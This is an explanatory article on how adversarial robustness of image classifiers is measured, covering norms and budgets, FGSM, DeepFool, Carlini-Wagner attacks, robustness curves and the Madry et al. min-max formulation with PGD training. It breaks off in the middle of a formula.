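# Measuring adversarial robustness: metrics, the Madry et al. min-max formulation, and the problem of comparable numbers

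## Adversarial examples and the first ways of measuring them, 2013 to 2016

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "whale" or "turtle". Many classifiers label nearly all ordinary pictures correctly but fail on a picture that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a model's ability to label pictures correctly despite such alterations its adversarial robustness.

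Robustness is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, which requires only a set of labeled test images. For robustness, researchers must also search for the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make, so the result depends on the model, how much alteration is allowed, and how effective the search is.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, traces research on deliberately misleading inputs back to at least 2004. Such research on neural networks began in earnest when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that these networks have adversarial examples too. Their altered versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, looked identical to the originals. An altered picture made to fool one network often fooled others, including ones with a different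 design or different training data.

### The loss and the input gradient

Let *x* be a picture, stored as *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and let *y* be its true label. A classifier with parameters θ computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Its loss, L(θ, *x*, *y*), is a number that grows as the model gives less weight to the true label.

Training lowers the loss by changing θ. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The same calculation can also give the gradient with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL. This input gradient contains, for each value in the picture, the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Ordinary training doesn't use it because the pictures stay fixed. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the input gradient to change the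 picture in a direction that raises the loss.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

Any picture becomes a different picture if one changes it enough, so "slightly" needs a definition. The usual one takes a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change, and sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. Four norms are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
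- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two pictures.
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows all the values in a picture to change at once, each by up to eight steps, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. This is the standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside the standard budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on the same pictures.

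Those three budgets allow quite different attacks, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If each of them changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and the ℓ1 size is about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can instead use it all on one value and change it by 127/255, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8/255.

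Papers that use the same norm can still measure it differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, counted ℓ0 in pixels, while an earlier ℓ0 attack counted each of a pixel's three colour values separately. A pixel with all three values changed therefore counts as 1 under their convention and 3 under the earlier one. They also declined to call any norm the right one, since none matches human perception exactly.

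The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model with every defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

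Most evaluations assume white-box access. This assumption is less generous to the attacker than it looks, because someone with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the altered pictures against the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Assuming white-box access also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security engineering that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works.

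### Fixing the budget

Robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of inputs the model still answers correctly when the attacker uses the budget ε as well as possible. Clean accuracy is the same fraction with no attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the question cheap to put to a network. Their fast gradient sign method treats the loss as a straight-line function near the picture. For a small change η,

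$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget each entry of η can be anything from −ε to +ε, and the entries do not compete with one another. The right-hand side is therefore largest when every entry takes its full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

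The whole attack takes one gradient calculation and one step.

The derivation also contains their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. For a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the step shifts the output by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ size of the change to the input stays at ε. A handwritten digit from the MNIST set has 784 values and an ImageNet picture at a common resolution of 299 by 299 has 268,203, so with equal average weights, the same invisible change of size ε moves the output about 340 times as far for the ImageNet picture. Random noise does not add up like this, because its positive and negative parts mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, which are built to be easy to train, behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

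Their measurements were error rates at a fixed ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A stronger network, called a maxout network, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. These error rates correspond to robust accuracies of 0.1%, 10.6% and 12.85%.

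The researchers chose an ε of 0.25 for MNIST because each pixel is more or less ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily after a change of that size. The same ε would be enormous on photographs. For CIFAR-10, the researchers rescaled the images first, so the ε of 0.1 is not on the pixel scale used for MNIST and cannot be compared with a modern 8/255.

For a linear model, the single step is exactly the worst change allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression on threes and sevens, where the step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, a linear model is only an approximation, so the step may miss a worse change nearby. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later used a repeated version of the step, projected gradient descent (PGD), for both testing and adversarial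 training, which trains a model on freshly attacked inputs.

### Fixing the failure

The other early question turns the problem around. Require that the model fail, and ask how small a change is enough. Szegedy and colleagues had asked it this way from the start. For each picture they looked for the closest picture, in ℓ2 distance, to which the network gave a chosen wrong label. They could not impose that condition directly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead,

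$$c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x'),$$

where the loss falls as the network moves towards the wrong label and the new picture x′ must keep its values between 0 and 1. They solved this with a standard optimiser called L-BFGS, searched over *c* for the value that gave the closest adversarial example, and reported the average distance for each network. The method was slow, too slow for large datasets.

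*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) made the search for the nearest adversarial example much faster. For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, the closest image with the other label lies straight across the boundary, at a distance of |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖₂, and can be computed directly. DeepFool replaces a real network with its linear approximation at the current image, computes the nearest boundary between the current class and any other, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. In the paper's experiments, the method usually took fewer than three iterations.

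They then proposed measuring a classifier's robustness with a single number, the average of Δ(*x*)/‖*x*‖₂, where Δ(*x*) is the size of the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the model's label for a picture *x*, and ‖*x*‖₂ is the size of the picture itself. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the DeepFool estimate was 0.0019, so a change about five hundred times smaller than the picture was typically enough to alter the label. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and L-BFGS gave nearly equal estimates, 0.023 and 0.024, but L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per picture and DeepFool about one.

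Carlini and Wagner went back to the weighted sum and replaced the loss with a function of the raw class scores that reaches zero exactly when the chosen wrong class overtakes all the others. They also rewrote each pixel value in terms of a hyperbolic tangent, which kept it between 0 and 1, and found a good *c* by twenty steps of binary search. They tried seven loss functions, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was the ordinary cross-entropy loss that earlier work had mostly recommended. They built separate attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and each found an adversarial example for every picture they tried.

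They also ran DeepFool on their own networks. The smallest ℓ2 change it found averaged 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. Their own attack, run on the same networks, lowered those averages to 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32.

Average distances look like plain physical quantities, but several choices go into them:

- **The target.** On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 distance was 0.17 to the easiest wrong class, 0.33 to a random one and 0.51 to the hardest.
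- **Pictures the model already gets wrong.** Carlini and Wagner gave them a distance of zero when the attacker could take the easiest class. Their CIFAR-10 network was right 80% of the time, so about a fifth of the distances behind that 0.17 should be zeros. DeepFool's definition starts from whatever label the model gives, right or wrong, so a misclassified picture still adds a positive distance.
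- **Failed searches.** Carlini and Wagner averaged over successes only. On MNIST, with the hardest wrong class as the target, one of their weaker functions gave an average of 2.93 and a better one 6.03. The weaker function had succeeded on only 18% of its attempts, presumably the easy ones, and the better function on all of them. Read without the success rates, the two averages put the attacks in the wrong order.

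DeepFool divides the distance by the size of the picture, which is another such choice, and Carlini and Wagner did not do this. They also warned against comparing distances between models for different datasets. Fooling a model takes about ten times as many altered pixels in an ImageNet picture as in an MNIST digit, but the ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels.

### Both numbers come from one curve

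Accuracy at a fixed budget and average smallest change are two ways of summarizing the same data. Carlini and colleagues list both definitions side by side as common options.

Suppose the smallest change that makes the model get picture *i* wrong is known exactly, and call it dᵢ, with dᵢ = 0 if the model gets the unaltered picture wrong. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on that picture when dᵢ ≤ ε and fails when dᵢ > ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of the *N* test pictures whose smallest fooling change is larger than ε, which is how Scionis and colleagues define it:

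$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,].$$

Plotted against ε, this is the robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy and steps down each time ε reaches some picture's dᵢ. Each picture adds 1/*N* to the height of the curve from 0 up to dᵢ and nothing after that, so it adds dᵢ/*N* to the area underneath. Adding up all the pictures gives

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

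A fixed-budget test measures the height of the curve at one point, while the average smallest change is the area under the whole curve.

A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, gives the whole curve from one run once the distances are sorted. A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gets a distance from a fixed-budget attack by using binary search over ε to find the smallest budget at which the attack works.

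A single measurement of robustness can leave out a lot. In a small example, models A and B each classify five pictures correctly. The smallest changes that fool A, measured in ℓ∞ in units of 1/255, are 2, 9, 9, 10 and 10. For B they are 5, 7, 7, 16 and 20.

| Reading | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at budget 4 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at budget 8 | 80% | 40% | A |
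| Robust accuracy at budget 12 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Mean smallest change | 8 | 11 | B |
| Median smallest change | 9 | 7 | A |

At the usual budget of 8/255, A looks twice as robust as B, but at 4/255 and 12/255 B looks more robust. B also looks better by the mean, because two of its pictures are very hard to break. A looks better by the median, which doesn't depend on how hard those two are to break. All five rows are correct. Choosing between the models requires knowing what size of attack to expect or deciding which sizes matter.

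The robustness curves of real models also cross. Scionis and colleagues compared two published CIFAR-10 models and found robust accuracies of 58.9% and 70.3% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but the order reversed at larger budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) had proposed reporting the full curve instead of single-point figures, but single-budget results remained common. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget. Later metrics score the whole curve or, as in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024), the model's confidence across a range of budgets.

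### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The example assumed that the smallest changes were known, but for a real network they almost never are. Under a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 settings for each of its 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3780 permitted pictures. Nobody can try them all, and random sampling is hardly better. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

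So the tester runs an attack, which is a search with a starting point, a rule for choosing steps and a limit on their number. If the attack finds a permitted change that makes the model misclassify the picture, this proves that the model is not robust on that picture, and anyone can check the result. If it finds nothing, the tester can't tell from the result alone whether no such change exists or the search missed it.

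The distance an attack finds is at least as large as the true smallest distance, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running more attacks can lower this bound but never raise it, as long as one keeps the smallest change that any of them found for each picture. However, one cannot tell from the attacks alone how far the bound still is from the true robust accuracy.

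Because the error differs between models, it can change which one appears more robust. Suppose that in the example an attack finds B's distances exactly but overestimates each of A's by 50%, giving 3, 13.5, 13.5, 15 and 15. A's measured mean rises from 8 to 12, above B's 11, and its measured robust accuracy at budget 12 rises from 0% to 80%.

In the DeepFool measurements, the ranking of two ImageNet networks depended on the attack. CaffeNet was more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool, with relative distances of 0.0027 and 0.0019, but less robust under the fast gradient sign method, with distances of 0.035 and 0.047. The comparison is a little unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the model on 90% of the pictures, and measured the distances in ℓ2 although the attack was designed for ℓ∞.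 In ℓ∞, on smaller networks, its distances were only about two to three times DeepFool's.

They also retrained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. Attacks are especially unreliable for measuring the robustness of models trained against them, and here the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

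Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results show most clearly how much a single-step attack can miss. They required each attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of the images, while an iterative version that takes many small steps succeeded on 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues had designed the single-step method for speed and to demonstrate their linear explanation, and Carlini and colleagues later told researchers never to rely on it alone.

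Some attack failures are easy to detect. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If measured accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack has failed. The fast gradient sign method fails this kind of check on some datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get it to fool the model on every picture there, even with a very large ε. Passing the check is weak evidence that an attack is strong, since it can succeed at huge budgets and still miss most of the adversarial examples that exist at 8/255.

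The strongest attack on average may not be the strongest on a given model. On CIFAR-10, when attacks could choose the easiest wrong class, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack needed an average change of 0.0092, while the older repeated-step method needed 0.0078. Establishing a lower bound, a budget below which no attack can succeed, takes a mathematical proof. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that this was much harder in practice and that every attempt so far had needed approximations.

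## The min-max formulation of Madry et al., 2017

By 2016 researchers had several ways to attack a trained network, and some had begun to train networks on attacked pictures to make them more robust. Mądry and colleagues treated attacking and training as two halves of one optimisation problem. They first wrote down what a robust model should achieve, and then looked for a training method that would achieve it. Their objective is

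$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the formula, *x* is a picture with true label *y*, δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as all changes with an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss L. 𝔼 is the average of these highest losses over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution D. This average, ρ(θ), is the adversarial loss of a model with parameters θ. The outer minimisation is the search for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible.

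The attacker tries to solve the inner problem, for example with the fast gradient sign method. The outer problem is adversarial training. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for every picture. The attacker also chooses these changes after θ is fixed and so knows the finished model, as in the white-box setting.

Any loss can go into the formula. Suppose L is 1 when the model gets the picture wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The inner maximum is then 1 exactly when some allowed change causes an error, and ρ(θ) is one minus the robust accuracy. Training can't use this loss because it is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient gives no direction. Mądry and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label.

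### Wald and the versions of 2015

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the greatest possible risk. The field of robust optimisation uses the same idea to look for decisions that hold up under the worst data in an allowed set.

Two groups had applied the min-max objective to neural networks in 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, minimised the sum of each training picture's worst loss, which is the same objective with a finite training set in place of the distribution. They used a linear approximation of the network to find the worst change, which gives the fast gradient sign step under an ℓ∞ budget. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, reached the same objective from robust optimisation. They considered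 the inner problem intractable in general, so their training loop changed each picture by one step to raise the loss, then updated the parameters by one step to lower it. They expected this to double the training time.

Shaham and colleagues tested their networks with weaker attacks than their formula calls for. They collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits that fooled an ordinary network, and their best retrained network classified 79.96% of them correctly. But those digits were made to fool the ordinary network, not the retrained one. When they attacked the retrained networks directly, they used only the fast gradient sign method.

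Mądry and colleagues objected in particular to a result of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture flat grey and reduce any classifier to guessing, so the attack must have been failing.

### A linear model, where the worst case has a formula

The inner problem has an exact solution when the classifier is linear. For example, suppose a picture has three values, *x* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and the true label *y* = +1. A classifier with weights *w* = (2, −1, 1) predicts the label from the sign of *w*·*x* = 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1. The margin, *y*(*w*·*x*), is positive when the prediction is correct, and here it is 1.1.

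With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third values by 0.1 and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The attacked picture is (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) and its margin is 0.7. Each value can reduce the margin by ε times the size of its weight, so no allowed change does more damage:

$$\text{worst margin} = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 1.1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.7.$$

Here ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is the cross-entropy for two classes. It rises from 0.287 to 0.403. The worst margin reaches zero at ε = 1.1/4 = 0.275, and the predicted label flips above that value.

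The trainer then chooses *w* to make the average of this worst-case loss small. Doubling every weight doesn't help against the attacker, since it doubles both the margin and the attacker's effect on it, so the label still flips at 0.275. The trainer has to find weights with a larger margin *relative to* ‖*w*‖₁.

### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

A deep network has no such formula for the worst change. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

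$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The search starts at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the input gradient, moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the projection Π to bring the result back into the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value separately. The method is called projected gradient descent because going up the loss is the same as descending its negative.

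For a colour value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the search might start at 105. If raising the value raises the loss, the next step gives 107 and the one after it 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the sign of the gradient changes, the next step lowers the value instead. The single-step method can't change direction like this because it uses only the gradient at the original picture.

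Adversarial training with PGD runs this search inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures.
2. Choose a random starting point within the budget for each picture.
3. Hold θ fixed and take the chosen number of PGD steps.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the attacked pictures, with their original labels.
5. Move θ a small step against that gradient, and begin again with the next batch.

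For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They ran the attack only once per image in each batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Even so, each parameter update on CIFAR-10 needs eight gradient calculations, seven for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training needs one.

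### What Danskin's theorem allows

Step 4 of the loop treats the attacked picture as fixed data. This needs a justification, since the worst change depends on θ and moves when θ moves. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed change to one picture can cause. By a classical result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, the trainer may ignore the movement under certain conditions. If the loss is continuously differentiable in θ, the allowed set is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of pixel changes), and a single change δ* gives the highest loss, then

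$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The linear example confirms it. At the attacked picture (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is −0.332 times that picture. Differentiating the full worst-case formula, with its ε‖*w*‖₁ term, gives the same gradient. One step of size 1 against this gradient changes the weights to about (2.13, −0.87, 1.10). The worst-case loss falls from 0.403 to 0.360, and the budget needed to flip the label rises from 0.275 to 0.304.

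Deep networks break the conditions in several ways. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argued that training never lands exactly on a kink in practice. A general version of the theorem covers such networks, but as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, it still requires at least one optimal attack. A suboptimal attack can even give a gradient of zero, which stalls training.

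PGD finds only a point from which small steps no longer help, not an optimal attack. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as a heuristic that works well in practice but to which the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by noting that if PGD has found the worst change within some smaller region of S, the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update makes progress against that attacker. The update may not help against an attacker who can use all of S.

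A more serious problem is that Mądry and colleagues drew a false inference from the theorem. They concluded that if several changes tie for the highest loss, the trainer can use any of them, because a step against its gradient lowers φ as long as the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof established that a step along the gradient raises φ, but when changes tie, a step in the opposite direction doesn't necessarily lower it.

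To see why, suppose a model has two parameters, and two changes to a picture tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is (1, 2) under the first change and (1, −2) under the second. If an attack returns the first change, the trainer moves the parameters by −η(1, 2), where η is the learning rate. To first order, the loss under the first change falls by 5η but the loss under the second rises by 3η, so the highest loss goes up, however small η is. Moving by −η(1, 0), against the average of the two gradients, would have lowered both losses by η.

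Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this correction. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the method takes several adversarial examples for each picture and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training at first, but PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values for each batch. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory can't explain this. So the counterexample invalidates a proof that people had relied on, but it isn't evidence that ties do much harm in ordinary training.

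Even with correct gradients, the loop may not converge. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, proved convergence for a related method that updates the attack and the model together, but only for losses that are convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the attack. They noted that deep networks don't meet these conditions. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a version in which the attacker and trainer take turns, each responding optimally to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

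Mądry and colleagues showed experimentally that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They generated those attacks with PGD, so the result is good evidence that training solves the min-max problem against PGD, but weaker evidence about the true maximum loss.

### 100,000 restarts

To test how good PGD's answers are, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, though the latter networks had much lower losses.

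The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. So the inner problem had many separate local maxima of almost equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much higher maxima, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system must withstand every attacker with realistic computing time but need not withstand one with unlimited time.

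If PGD reaches similar losses from 100,000 random starts, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three starts in 100,000 lead to a much higher loss. However, every run followed gradients of the same loss, so no number of restarts would find a maximum that those gradients don't lead to. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

Even when PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses, they can differ in whether they cause a particular image to be misclassified. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, a single run of 40-step PGD left 93.2% of the test digits correctly classified. With 20 restarts, counting a digit as misclassified if any run succeeded, the figure was 90.4%. The result for about 280 of the 10,000 digits therefore depended on where the search started.

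### Robust accuracy and the size of the network

The MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Adding attack steps lowered its accuracy, as adding restarts had. With 100 steps, accuracy was 91.8% with one run and 89.3% with 20. The error rate rose from 6.8% under the weakest of these PGD settings to 10.7% under the strongest, with no change to the network or the budget. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method alone.

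For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained a simple network and a version of it with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways.

| Network and training | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, fast gradient sign | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
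| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on fast gradient sign examples classified images attacked that way more accurately than clean ones, but failed completely against PGD. The single-step attack makes a narrow range of changes, which the networks had learned to recognise. Testing the wide network only with the attack used in training would have given a robust accuracy of 95.1%, although its accuracy against PGD was zero.

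Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs larger networks, since a boundary that keeps a whole box around each picture on the correct side is more complicated than one that separates only the pictures themselves. The clearest evidence comes from MNIST, where they started with a tiny network, with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they gave every digit the same label. On CIFAR-10, using a wider network with PGD training raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, but accuracy against 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points.

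These figures are for white-box attacks. When the attacker had to craft adversarial examples on an independently trained copy and transfer them, the wide PGD-trained network classified 64.2% of the images correctly, 18 percentage points more than under direct attack.

Much of the MNIST network's resistance came from the fact that most pixels in a digit image are close to fully black or fully white, which is not true of photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter acts as a brightness threshold, so any pixel far enough below the threshold gives an output of zero whatever the attacker does within the budget. When the researchers tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

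Thresholds also make robustness harder to measure. Below the threshold the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. Mądry and colleagues reported that the network kept fairly good accuracy against ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, a size that can confuse even people. PGD generated those attacks too, so the result may partly reflect missing gradients.

### A goal, an estimate and a recipe

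Researchers measure models against the min-max formula in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all three are called "Madry" or "PGD".

As a definition of the goal, the min-max formula guarantees high robust accuracy when the adversarial loss ρ(θ) is low enough. If the cross-entropy on a picture is below log 2, about 0.693, the model gives the true label more than half the probability, so its answer is right. A picture whose worst loss stays below 0.693 is therefore safe from every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Every picture that an attacker can break has a worst loss of at least 0.693. Since ρ(θ) is the average worst loss, the share of such pictures can't exceed ρ(θ)/0.693. An adversarial loss of 0.07 would guarantee a robust accuracy of about 90% or more.

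Like robust accuracy, ρ(θ) cannot be measured exactly. PGD returns the highest loss it has found, which may be lower than the true maximum. If the average loss under PGD is 0.07, the true ρ(θ) could be far higher, so the bound of 90% no longer follows. Madry et al. sometimes wrote as if PGD found the true maximum, as when they said that a network robust to PGD would withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". That was a conjecture about attackers, supported by the restarts and by tests with other attacks. They published their networks and invited others to break them, and researchers have since re-measured the CIFAR-10 network's robustness with stronger attacks.

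PGD training became the baseline for comparing new defences, but it doesn't specify the network, the number of steps or when to stop training. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) used ten-step PGD to train a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the wide network of 2017. At its best point in training, the ResNet-18 reached 83.7% accuracy on clean images and 45.9% against 40-step PGD. The wide network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Both are results of "PGD training" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a new defence can look better or worse depending on which one it is compared with. Both networks' accuracies under attack are also well below the roughly 70% that the best networks in the same 2023 paper reached under strong attack.

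### The objection to the surrogate loss

Cross-entropy is a surrogate, a smooth loss used in place of the count of errors. Robey and colleagues argued that this substitution works for training but fails for attacks. The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a suitably scaled cross-entropy is never smaller than the error. Lowering this upper bound in training therefore limits how large the error can be, but an attacker who raises the bound may not increase the error.

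An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy loss can prefer a change that fails to one that succeeds. Suppose there are ten classes, and one allowed change to the input leads the model to give 11% probability to the true label, 9% to one wrong label and 10% to each of the other eight. The loss is 2.21, but the attack fails because the true label still has the highest probability. Another allowed change leads the model to give 49% to the true label and 51% to a wrong one, so the attack succeeds with a loss of only 0.71.

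This can happen only when the loss is between log 2 and log *K*, where *K* is the number of classes. Below log 2 the answer is always right. Above log *K* the true label has a probability of less than 1/*K*, so some other label must have a higher probability and the answer is wrong. For ten classes the range is 0.69 to 2.30. For two classes the range disappears, so the logistic example above doesn't have the problem.

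Robey and colleagues give a three-class example in which the inner maximisation is solved exactly and the attack still fails. The input has two values, and the class scores are −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The change that maximises the cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct class's score to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0, so the prediction is still correct. The change (0.57, 0.57) has the same ℓ2 size but gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third class. The cross-entropy is about 0.97 for the failed attack and 0.92 for the successful one.

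Their alternative gives the attacker a different objective, the largest amount by which any wrong class outscores the true one:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

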